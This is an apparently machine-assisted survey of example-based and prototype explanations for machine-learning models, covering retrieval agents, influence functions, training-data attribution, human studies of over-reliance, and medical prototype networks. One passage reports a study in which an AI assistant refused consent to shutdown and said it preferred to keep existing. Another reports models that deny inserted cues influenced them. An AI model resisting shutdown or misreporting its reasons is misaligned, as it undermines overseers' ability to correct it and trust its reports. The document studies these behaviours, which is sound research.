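π(a|s, M) = Σ μ(c|s, M) p_LLM(a|s, c), summed over the cases c in M

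Here μ is the probability of retrieving a case, and p_LLM is the probability that the language model chooses the action after seeing that case. Suppose the agent retrieves case 1 with probability 0.7 and case 2 with probability 0.3. If the model would search the web with probability 0.9 after seeing case 1 and 0.2 after seeing case 2, the overall probability of a search is 0.69, and it depends strongly on which case the agent retrieves. If the model would search with probability 0.8 after seeing either case, it makes no difference which one the agent retrieves. The formula has the same form in both situations, so a log showing that the agent retrieved case 1 does not prove that case 1 affected the action.

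Other designs keep less of the original case. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) extracts reusable templates from the plans of completed tasks, mainly to save money. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) has agents draw general lessons from their cases instead of showing the cases to the model as examples. These lessons may be more useful for the next task than the cases themselves, but they are worse explanations if nobody can trace them to those cases.

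### Prototypes for text

Prototype networks avoid this dependence on what the model does with a retrieved case, because their output layer works directly on the comparisons. In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) adapted the design that Li and colleagues had used for handwritten digits. Their network, ProtoTEx, uses a sentence's distances from 20 prototypes to judge whether the sentence, taken from a news article, contains propaganda such as loaded language or exaggeration. It explains the result by showing the training sentences closest to the most influential prototypes. For a sentence about a "feeding frenzy" over a politician, these included one about a "witch hunt".

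One of the 20 prototypes represents sentences without propaganda, which otherwise have little in common. ProtoTEx scored 0.75 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed propaganda and false alarms, matching the language model it was built on. A plain nearest-neighbour classifier scored 0.67.

In an early version, nearly all the prototypes had the same neighbours. The five training sentences closest to each of the 20 prototypes included only 17 different sentences, out of a possible 100. After the researchers normalised the distances, there were 88. Without this step, people would have seen much the same examples whichever prototypes had mattered.

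Das and colleagues argue that the explanations are faithful by design, because the output layer receives only the distances to the prototypes. This is true of the prototypes, but the sentences shown to the reader are only training examples that lie near them. Removing one of those sentences from the display would not change the prediction, and removing it from the training data would change it only if retraining moved the network or its prototypes far enough.

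The researchers also tested whether the examples helped people predict the network's decision. Participants recruited online saw a sentence with five examples and chose between "definitely", "probably", "probably not", "definitely not" and "no idea". They were right 50% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 43.3% with random ones. Picking one of the five options at random would be right 40% of the time, since two count as correct for any sentence.

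The advantage of ProtoTEx's examples over random ones may be smaller than it looks. Participants gave no prediction in 23.3% of responses with random examples, compared with 8% with ProtoTEx's. Among the responses that did give a prediction, about 56% were right with random examples and 54% with ProtoTEx's. So ProtoTEx's examples seem to have made people more willing to answer, but no more accurate when they answered.

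In a related task, participants had to recognise propaganda themselves, and did so 59% of the time without help. Seeing the network's prediction and examples together raised this to 84% when the network was right and lowered it to 26% when it was wrong. The examples alone lowered it to 38% when the network was wrong. People evidently took the examples as evidence about the sentence, even though the researchers had warned them that the network was wrong half the time.

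Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, moved from classifying text to writing it. Their system, PRISM, compares the network's final vector z with a bank of prototypes. The largest version has 1.6 billion parameters and 16,384 prototypes, of which it uses at most 32 for each token. It rebuilds z from these prototypes, leaving a remainder r:

z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + r

Each p is a prototype and each a is its similarity to z. The output layer W, which turns the vector into scores for all possible next words, is linear, so the scores split in the same way:

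scores = a₁Wp₁ + a₂Wp₂ + … + Wr

Each prototype therefore adds a fixed pattern of points, scaled by how well it matches. In a smaller version trained on children's stories, the text "it can be fixed with a little" activated one prototype that favoured "bit", one that favoured "help" and another that favoured "love" and "care". PRISM can also retrieve training passages near each prototype.

This has little effect on accuracy. On seven standard tests, the largest version averaged 48.95%, compared with 48.89% for an ordinary network trained on the same 10 billion tokens. With a different training collection, it scored 47.32% and the ordinary network scored 49.67%.

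Removing the prototypes does change the output. In the model trained on stories, removing their contributions increased the prediction loss by about 8, from a starting value of 1.25, while removing the remainder increased it by only about 0.6. Ley and colleagues also took the largest model and suppressed 86 prototypes associated with sexual content. Another language model rated the sexual content of the resulting text from 0 to 2, and the average rating fell from 0.668 to 0.154 with no loss of quality. However, they subtracted five times the prototypes' contribution, which pushes the model away from sexual content instead of just removing the push towards it. The experiment is good evidence that the prototypes can control the output, but it overstates how much they originally contributed.

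Removing a prototype also differs from removing the training passages near it. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that retraining without those passages could change the rest of the network, including which prototypes become active, and leave such experiments to future work.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

For ordinary language models, the starting point is *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Grosse, Bae and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and the University of Toronto. They found a way to approximate influence functions fast enough for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used it to estimate how much adding one more copy of a passage to the training data would change the log-probability of a given answer.

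In one answer, an AI assistant did not consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages mostly shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". One of them was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and the second was about a man struggling to survive in the desert. These passages shared the answer's theme but few of its words.

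These results don't show that the assistant got its answer from the science-fiction scene. An influence of 1 means that another copy of the passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7, while an influence of 0.1 would raise it by about 10%. For the eight answers whose influences Grosse and colleagues plotted, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. The top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the answer, with the rest spread thinly over a great many others. The researchers also studied smaller models than the one that wrote the answer, and these had not had the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant. Their results are therefore about how a model became able to produce such an answer, not why the assistant gave it.

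The passages closest in topic to a prompt are not always the most influential. Passages had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For a question about the first American president, a passage that mentioned George Washington before the office would have little influence, although a search by topic might rank it highly.

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the result of adjusting a finished model to fit an extra example while keeping its parameters and outputs close to what they were, because removing passages and retraining would have taken too much computation. The estimates agreed fairly well with the results, but adjusting a finished model isn't the same as training one without the passage. Ley and colleagues found that PRISM could rank passages 470 times faster, and that its rankings overlapped substantially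 with those from Grosse and colleagues' method. They use that method as a reference but don't assume it is correct, since two estimates can agree and both be wrong.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches a model's training text for exact matches with its answer, rather than estimating influence. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. The largest was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about 4.5 seconds because the text is sorted in advance, which lets the system find a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary.

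The system first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches made of the rarest words, about 23 for a typical answer of 458 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer together. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the system found documents containing the same words, so a user could open the source and check the claim.

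Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes of the answer or as supporting evidence for it. They did not test whether removing a matched document would change the answer. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, none of which was necessary for the answer, and a document that influenced the answer may share no phrase with it.

Two later applications illustrate these limits. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the matched text was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. This may be partly because decisions are short, but the matches gave little evidence of why the model decided as it did. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables often prevented OLMoTrace from ranking the true source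 of the code first, because each new name interrupts the match. This was a problem for stretches longer than 15 tokens, while very short ones often contained no renamed variable.

### Removing the named examples

Some researchers have tested attribution methods by removing the training examples a method identified and retraining the model. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in the training data, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada, so that the model learned to give wrong answers. The researchers then deleted the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each planted fact and retrained the model. The retrained models gave the false answers less often when the deletions came from attribution methods than when they came from simpler baselines. This shows directly that removing the identified examples can change a model's answers. But planted facts are easy to trace, because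 they come from a limited number of examples and nothing else in the data is likely to teach them.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) applied the same kind of test to ordinary generated text. For four texts, the researchers retrained small models without the 20, 50 or 100 training examples that their method ranked highest, at most 0.6% of the data. The models' loss on the texts rose more than when rival methods chose the examples, so the new method had found examples that mattered more. But a higher loss only means that the model assigns the same text a lower probability, and it might still write something very similar. Four texts are also too few to show how often the method succeeds.

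Deletion tests of this kind require too much retraining to be practical for large models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two substitutes that researchers often use. One is to retrain models on random subsets of the data and check whether an attribution method predicts how the resulting models differ. The other is to check whether the method ranks passages known to support a fact near the top. This second test measures how well the method finds supporting passages, which may have little effect on the model's answer, because removing one of many passages that state the same fact would probably change nothing.

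*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution methods by whether they improve decisions about what to train on. It also argues that attribution's distinctive use is to explain why some data work better. The proposed test would be useful in practice, but a method could pass it by helping developers choose better data in general, without correctly explaining any particular answer.

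### When the model names its own reasons

Asking the model takes much less work than any of this. A chatbot asked about a loan can name a company that was once in similar trouble. The comparison may be very convincing even if the model came up with it after reaching its answer, as people sometimes do. To test the model's explanation, researchers need to know what influenced the answer.

Researchers usually test this by changing the prompt. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switched to D, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning described the cue's influence. One of the seven types of cue was a set of misleading worked examples, so the study also tested whether models report following examples. Reasoning models, which are trained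 by reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing before answering, described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than the other models tested. The researchers caution that their tasks were artificial.

Training can improve such reports. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserted random adverbs or a user's opinion into prompts and trained models to detect whether the insertion had influenced their answers. On a scale where 0 means no relation between the reports and the real influences and 1 means perfect agreement, one model's score rose from about 0 to 0.54 for random words and from 0.04 to 0.66 for opinions. Yet when explaining their answers in words, the trained models often still wrote that the inserted word had not affected them. Models needed a separate round of reinforcement learning to learn to mention the influences.

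Another way to train models is to give them explanations to imitate. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used a separate attribution method to find the most influential word in each input and built the training explanations around that word. The model learns any errors the attribution method makes, so its explanations can only be as faithful as that method.

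These experiments mostly concern words and opinions. The worked examples come closest to precedents, but they were in the prompt, where researchers could add or remove them. A company that the model recalls from its training is much harder to test. If influence is usually spread as thinly as Grosse and colleagues found, a single precedent will rarely be the main source of an answer, even if the model learned about it in training. Checking only the answers that a cue has changed also misses cases where the model names an influence that wasn't there, a mistake that seems especially likely when a model is asked for a precedent.

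An agent with a case memory is easier to check because its log lists the cases it retrieved. If it cites a borrower who defaulted but is not on the list, the comparison did not come from that retrieval. If the borrower is on the list, a developer can change the recorded outcome from "defaulted" to "repaid" and run the agent again. If the agent still recommends refusing the loan for the same stated reason, its explanation was wrong.

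## Do people judge a model better when they are shown examples?

Suppose a bank explains its model's decisions to loan officers by showing them past borrowers, and wants to know whether this helps. It could ask the officers how much they like the explanations. It could hide the model's decision and see whether they can predict it from the past borrowers, or show them the decision and ask whether it is a mistake. It could also compare how well they lend with and without the explanations.

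These tests can give different results. An officer may like seeing past borrowers and learn to predict the model's refusals from them, yet still accept a mistaken refusal. Researchers call this over-reliance. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), the term usually means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate.

Many of the experiments use photographs of birds. Few people can tell 200 species apart, so participants have to use the explanations instead of what they already know.

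### Spotting a wrong answer from its prototypes

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of explanation in 19 online studies, each with 50 people. The four were ProtoPNet's matches, ProtoTree's path of yes-or-no decisions, and two kinds of saliency map.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was right. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the right predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, they believed 66.0% of the right predictions and 62.8% of the wrong ones. Someone who believes every prediction will believe all the right ones, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone. ProtoPNet's gap of about 20 points suggests that its explanations somewhat helped participants tell right predictions from wrong ones. ProtoTree's gap was only about 3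 points, and Kim and colleagues could not distinguish these participants' judgements from guesses. The participants did understand decision trees, since they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice tree correctly.

In the main task, participants saw explanations for four possible species, without the species' names, and picked the one they thought was right. Guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time. On photographs that the network had classified correctly, participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. With GradCAM, one of the saliency maps, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time on such photographs but only 26.4% on those its network had misclassified. Kim and colleagues did not test prototypes on misclassified photographs.

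Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings were almost uncorrelated with the network's scores (0.06). Hoffmann and colleagues had produced such mismatches by altering photographs, but this study used ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation for ProtoPNet either, though judging by their reported p-values, that comparison had only about ten data points.

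People nevertheless liked having explanations. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants would use it instead. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk tasks such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk tasks such as driving. Participants were thus willing to give up more accuracy for explanations when the risk was higher, even though the explanations often failed to reveal mistakes.

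### Guessing what the network answered

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, got much better results when they showed people a network's ten best matches for a photograph and asked instead which class the network had chosen, right or wrong. In separate experiments, they asked whether a prototype showed a relevant part of the bird, car or animal, and whether a prototype and its match showed similar things. The table gives the percentage of positive or correct answers. Deformable ProtoPNet, SPARROW and TesNet are variants of ProtoPNet.

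| Network | Prototype shows a relevant part | Match looks similar | People guess the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

The last two columns show that people could nearly always tell what ProtoPNet had answered, although they thought that most of its matches did not look similar. This is probably because every prototype was shown with its class number and a confidence score. If eight of the ten prototypes belong to class 57, the network probably answered 57, and people can work that out without looking at the birds. Davoodi and colleagues also left out photographs for which the network would have answered differently using only the ten best matches.

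ProtoPool's result fits this explanation. Its prototypes can belong to several classes, so the researchers listed three numbers beside each one, which made counting much less useful. Even these photographs were unusually easy, because ProtoPool kept the same answer in only 12% of cases when limited to its ten best matches.

So the 96% shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's vote, but not that they understand why two patches count as similar or would notice a wrong answer. In the test of ProtoConcepts, people who saw ProtoPNet's explanations without probabilities did no better than guessing.

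Davoodi and colleagues make some fair criticisms of HIVE. It asked for finely graded ratings, which people may use differently. It also hid the similarity scores, which are part of the real explanation, and marked the patches with rectangles that can be much larger than the region that mattered. Better displays might have improved HIVE's results. But a loan officer can normally see the model's decision already, and she needs to know whether to accept it.

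### Neighbours that help with the model and mislead about the picture

Predicting a model's answers is more useful when it lets people foresee the model's mistakes. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label a photograph as baseball-related. Participants judged three sets of 20 photographs and learned the classifier's answer after each one. In the second and third sets, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, found on a two-dimensional map of the classifier's latent space.

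In the last set, the group shown neighbours predicted an average of 14.3 of the 20 answers correctly, and the other group 12.8. The difference was statistically clear, but the classifier was right about 14 photographs in every set. Someone who could recognise baseball and always expected the classifier to be right would have scored about 14, almost as many as the group shown neighbours.

Participants evidently used the neighbours. They gained most on photographs whose neighbours belonged to the class the classifier chose, and did worse when few neighbours belonged to it. But the neighbours also changed what people saw in the photograph itself. The group shown neighbours recognised whether a picture was about baseball 98.9% of the time before the neighbours appeared, and 92.4% and 93.4% of the time afterwards. The other group stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, 56% of those who saw neighbours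 gave the right label, compared with 99% of those who did not.

Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect would probably be smaller with ordinary photographs. Still, an example that is good evidence about a classifier can be bad evidence about the picture, and people confuse the two kinds of evidence. The readers who saw ProtoTEx's example sentences had the same difficulty when trying to recognise propaganda.

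### Similar pictures make errors look right

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested whether people could spot a classifier's errors when shown neighbours it had used to make its decision. Their plain nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the 20 most similar training images. Two new classifiers start with the 50 most similar images, re-rank them by comparing small patches, and take the vote among the top 20.

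The explanation for each classifier consisted of up to five neighbours from the predicted class. For the new classifiers, the display also had boxes around the five pairs of patches that had determined the ranking. Another group saw the predictions of an ordinary network with no explanation. Altogether, 709 people judged 30 predictions each, and half of the predictions in the pool were wrong. These are the percentages for birds, with the better of the two new classifiers in the last row:

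| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 41.2 | 65.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3 | 33.2 | 64.8 |
| Neighbours with matched patches | 86.0 | 53.5 | 69.7 |

(The 96.3% follows from the other two figures in its row, since the last column is the average of the first two.)

Seeing neighbours without boxes made people more willing to accept any prediction, right or wrong, and they accepted two thirds of the wrong ones. The search returns images that resemble the photograph whether or not the prediction is right, so a wrong label usually comes with convincing pictures. The boxes reduced this effect, perhaps because they showed when the classifier had matched a piece of background. When Nguyen and colleagues removed only the boxes, people's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 65.7%.

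All participants, including those given no explanation, had just seen six representative photographs of the predicted species. The experiment therefore measures what similar examples add for people who have already seen typical ones, and plain neighbours added nothing. People who had seen no examples might have gained more.

On ImageNet, by contrast, whose everyday objects most people already recognise, participants did best without an explanation. They judged 81.6% of the predictions correctly, compared with 75.8% for those shown plain neighbours and at most 78.9% for those shown matched patches. The groups judged different classifiers on different photographs, so some of this difference may be because the errors were easier to spot for some groups than for others.

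Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accuracy would change if the classifier labelled the photographs it was confident about and people judged the rest. For everyday objects, this raised accuracy from 85.4% to 87.9% with the classifier that had done best on birds. But the ordinary network, with no explanation, gained just as much, going from 86.1% to 88.6%, so the improvement seems to come from dividing the work sensibly. For birds, the average gain was only 0.02 points, and the team without explanations was again the most accurate.

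### Neighbours from several classes

The same group then changed which neighbours people saw. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) take one neighbour from each of the most probable classes and call these probable-class nearest neighbours. If the classifier labels a bird a Caspian tern, the viewer sees the most similar Caspian tern and the most similar bird from each of four other probable species.

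The system also uses the neighbours to make its decision. For each of the ten most probable species, a second network compares the new photograph with the nearest training image of that species and gives a score between 0 and 1 for whether the two show the same species. The system multiplies this score by the classifier's original probability. Suppose the classifier gives Caspian tern 0.5 and elegant tern 0.3, and the comparisons score 0.4 and 0.9. The products are 0.20 and 0.27, so the answer changes to elegant tern. This method raised accuracy on birds from 85.8% to 88.6%. The neighbours explain why the order changed, but not how the classifier produced the original probabilities.

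Sixty people took part in the test. Thirty-three of them saw five neighbours from the predicted species, and 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five most probable species. Both groups had to say whether the prediction was right:

| Neighbours shown | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the predicted species | 91.0 | 22.3 | 54.6 |
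| One from each of five species | 79.8 | 49.3 | 64.6 |

People who saw examples of only the predicted species could not know that another species looked just as similar. When they also saw examples of competing species, they caught more than twice as many errors. They rejected more correct predictions too, but they became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The gap between how often they accepted each grew from about 13 percentage points to 29.

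Whether this would help in practice depends on how often the model is wrong. Half of the predictions in the experiment were wrong, but the system is right about 88.6% of bird photographs. If people kept the same habits at that rate, their accuracy would be:

- with one species: 0.886 × 0.910 + 0.114 × 0.223 = 0.83
- with five species: 0.886 × 0.798 + 0.114 × 0.493 = 0.76

So the better explanation would lead to more wrong judgements overall, because people would doubt the model more often when it was right, as it usually is. Someone who accepted every prediction would be right 88.6% of the time, more often than either group. On these figures, showing five species increases accuracy only if the model is wrong more than about 29% of the time. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing an error is much worse than rechecking a right answer, the rival species may be worth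 showing even when the model is usually right. People might also judge predictions differently as they learned how reliable the model was.

### Over-reliance without examples

Recent experiments show that people over-rely on other kinds of explanation too. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which a system disagreed with a person's first choice. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read an explanation in words trusted the system 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. They were more sceptical overall, but better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

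In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in words increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people resist wrong advice. Participants overrode 40.0% of it without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Neither experiment tested past cases, so they cannot show whether a case is more or less persuasive than a written reason. But they do suggest that an explanation that helps people accept right answers does not necessarily help them notice wrong ones. The rival species in the bird experiment gave people evidence against the prediction, whereas an explanation that only supports the prediction gives them none.

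### What people say they like

In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson examined people's opinions of examples. Their system predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, using 85 past cases described by facts such as body size, drinks and meals. It showed 89 participants the most similar past case alone, that case with a table of similarities and differences, that case with the same information in sentences, or that case with the most similar case that had the opposite outcome.

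Some participants filled in a form, while others answered questions one at a time as the system narrowed down the search. Gates and colleagues expected the questions to improve people's opinions by making the retrieval more visible, but they had no significant effect. Adding an account of the similarities to the case also had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that the case itself has most of the effect on people's opinions.

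This may be true of people's opinions, but the participants only rated the explanations on a five-point scale. They never had to predict the system's answers or decide whether to follow them. Pub visits are also easy to compare without help. People may need the similarity explained in fields where comparison is harder, such as the chemical composition of two tablets.

The ratings for opposite cases are a further reason for caution. Participants thought these cases made the explanation worse, and on average they rated the version with the table 0.3 to 0.4 points higher for information, convincingness and trust. Yet in the bird experiment, the neighbours that helped people catch errors were those from rival species. The two experiments differ in many ways, but evidence against the answer could well make an explanation less convincing and more useful, and a designer who chose by ratings alone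 would leave it out.

### Dodge's objection

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, gives four arguments that designers should not explain a model's decisions by pointing to similar training examples unless the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier or something close to it.

People seem to dislike explanations based on examples. Binns and colleagues compared four styles of written explanation for decisions about matters such as loans and insurance, and participants judged the one based on a similar case least favourably. Dodge and colleagues got the same result with predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, examples persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong, without improving their performance.

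His second reason is that the distance between cases may not be very informative. Two borrowers may both be safely above the threshold for a loan, while two others who differ by the same amount may be on opposite sides of it. If the bank's records leave out something important, borrowers with similar records may also be very different in reality.

Third, the examples can contradict the decision. Dodge's team used explanations such as "The training set contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana; 6 of them reoffended". For 16% of their test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome the model predicted. In those cases, the explanation gives the reader more reason to reject the decision than to accept it. Finally, a bank may no longer have its training data, or may not be allowed to show one customer's record to another.

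Dodge is right that a nearby case is a poor explanation of a model that does not compare cases. But he accepts examples as a sound explanation of a nearest-neighbour classifier, so this part of his argument is mainly against adding examples afterwards.

The evidence on what people like is mixed. Gates and colleagues report that Cunningham and colleagues found people thought a past case much more convincing than a rule in the alcohol task. People can also be right to be unconvinced. One participant in the reoffending study objected that the defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. This objection counts in the explanation's favour because the participant had understood how weak the evidence was.

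The contradictions can be useful for the same reason. If a bank's model refuses a loan but most borrowers with identical records repaid, the loan officer should look at the application again. Papernot and McDaniel's method applies this idea by giving a prediction low credibility when the neighbours have other labels. Showing cases from both sides of the decision would also partly answer the complaint about distance, because the officer could see how close the nearest approved borrower was. Privacy is a harder problem. It barely arises with photographs of sparrows, but someone may recognise a borrower from the records even after the names are removed.

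### Language models as substitute participants

Testing explanations on people is slow and hard to repeat, so in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tried replacing participants with language models that can also read images. They gave 14 of these models adapted versions of five earlier experiments and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had.

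They compare rankings because a language model could get every score wrong and still put the explanations in the right order. Suppose people score 60 with one explanation and 64 with another, while the language model scores 70 and 72. Its scores are too high by 10 and 8, but the order stays the same because these errors differ by only 2 points, less than the real difference of 4. If the language model had scored 71 and 69, its errors would have differed by 6 points, and the order would have been reversed.

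In one of the five experiments, 70 healthcare professionals were asked to improve a model's training data, each using one of three dashboards. The dashboards showed statistics about the data, the importance of each feature, or both. The rankings from 12 of the 14 language models tended to agree with the professionals' results, but the agreement was statistically clear for only five. Three dashboards can be ranked in only six ways, and half of those correlate positively with the right order, so a positive correlation for a single model means little.

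Kenny and colleagues expect language models to complement experiments with people, not replace them. The effects of showing examples may be too small for a language model to measure reliably. In the bird experiment with matched patches, people with plain neighbours and people with no explanation differed by less than one point in overall accuracy, so even a slight inconsistency in a language model's errors could reverse the order of the two groups. The savings may also be modest. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for one of their studies with 50 people, and they report that the real obstacle was designing a good test, which someone would still have to do for a language model.

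## Have example-based explanations helped doctors?

Designers of example-based systems often present medicine as the natural use for them, because doctors already compare new patients with ones they remember. Bektaş and Gönen (2025) make this argument in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, and imagine a model that gives a patient an intermediate risk because she resembles one past patient who died early and another who survived longer.

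Doctors may well like such explanations, but the explanations won't necessarily improve their diagnoses. According to *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), hospitals widely adopted another kind of diagnostic aid, programs that flag suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays), but an influential 2015 study found that these programs did not improve diagnosis.

### Keeping prototypes on the lesion

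Barnett and colleagues began by training an ordinary ProtoPNet on mammograms. It appeared accurate, but it relied on parts of the image that had no medical relevance. Their own system, IAIA-BL, corrects this with the help of a radiologist, who marked the informative parts of the edge of the lesion (the abnormal tissue) on 30 images. For other training images, a rough outline of the lesion was enough. Training then adds this penalty for each marked image:

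penalty = Σ ‖m × A‖ (prototypes of the image's own class) + Σ ‖A‖ (all other prototypes)

A is a prototype's heat map, and m is 0 inside the marked area and 1 outside it. Suppose a heat map has four cells, with values of 6 and 5 inside the marked area and 3 and 4 outside it. If the prototype belongs to the right class, only the outside cells count, and the penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If it belongs to another class, all four cells count, and the penalty is √(6² + 5² + 3² + 4²) ≈ 9.3.

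The network uses eleven prototypes to classify the lesion's edge as clearly defined, blurred or spiky. It then calculates the probability of cancer using only the scores for these three types. Adding ten points to the spiky score multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.8, while adding ten to the clearly defined score divides them by about 5.

The table compares IAIA-BL with ProtoPNet and an ordinary network. The first two rows give the AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The last two rows give the share of the most strongly highlighted pixels that fall in the right place. For the ordinary network, these shares come from two kinds of saliency map.

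| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of edge | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Cancer or not | 0.84 | not given | 0.87 |
| Highlighting inside the lesion | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.53 |
| Highlighting on the marked part of the edge | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.24 |

The markings greatly improved the highlighting without any visible loss of accuracy in recognising edges. IAIA-BL was slightly worse at predicting cancer, but the difference could be due to chance because that task had only 75 test images. Radiologists who estimated the probability of cancer for the same lesions scored 0.91, though they had more information than the network.

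The figure of 0.94 shows that the heat maps are on the lesion, as the penalty encourages. But a ProtoPNet-style score can also depend on pixels outside the highlighted region, so some of the evidence may have come from elsewhere. More than half of the highlighting was still outside the parts of the edge that the radiologist considered informative.

Barnett and colleagues point out that doctors recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being cancer. Changing an estimate from 95% to 5% would therefore make no difference to the patient. They argue that a model needs to give reasons to change anyone's decision. This is a sensible argument for showing prototypes, but they left testing whether radiologists decide better with prototypes to future work.

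### Three kinds of prototype for heart traces

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity through several channels, called leads. Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoECGNet*, built a prototype network that recognises 71 findings on ten-second recordings with twelve leads. Earlier prototype networks for ECGs had mostly dealt with heart rhythm, using one or two leads. Since a "part" of a heart trace is harder to define than a part of a bird, two physicians first sorted the findings by what a doctor has to look at:

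- Sixteen findings concern rhythm, which takes the whole recording to judge but often only one lead. Their prototypes cover all ten seconds.
- Fifty-two concern the shape of the waves. Their prototypes cover about 0.94 seconds across all twelve leads, and the network slides them along the recording to look for matches.
- Three, including disturbances of the body's salts, affect the whole trace. Their prototypes cover every lead for the full ten seconds.

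ProtoPNet's training pushes prototypes of different classes apart. This suits bird species, because a bird belongs to only one, but it makes little sense for heart conditions that usually occur together in the same patient. Sethi and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the prototypes of such conditions close and separates those of conditions that rarely coincide. This raised the average AUROC from 0.886 to 0.913, compared with 0.925 for the best ordinary network. Sorting the findings into three groups mattered less for accuracy, since a network that used only the short prototypes for all findings reached 0.909.

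A cardiologist and a specialist in internal medicine then rated the prototypes from 1 to 5. The cardiologist gave them an average of 4.29 for how typical they were of the condition, and the internist gave them 3.59. Both gave higher marks for clarity. But the doctors saw the prototypes without new patients or predictions, so the ratings do not show whether the network's matches made sense. Sethi and colleagues write that the model "appears" to have matched a raised section of the trace for one heart attack, so even the people who built the network had to infer what the match was based on. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the explanations improve diagnosis.

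The small loss of accuracy is not unusual. In *PiPViT* (2025), a prototype network for retinal scans was close in accuracy to the other networks tested, but an ordinary transformer was the most accurate on all four datasets, by 3.1% on average.

### Finding and removing shortcuts

PIP-Net's medical results are stronger evidence that prototypes are useful, though mainly to people who build and check models. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023), Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues trained it on X-rays from a Dutch hospital, labelled only by whether they showed a fracture. It classified 94.0% of hip images and 77.3% of ankle images correctly. One ankle prototype consistently located Weber B fractures, a common type, although the labels did not distinguish between types. Some less important prototypes focused on soft tissue with no apparent medical relevance.

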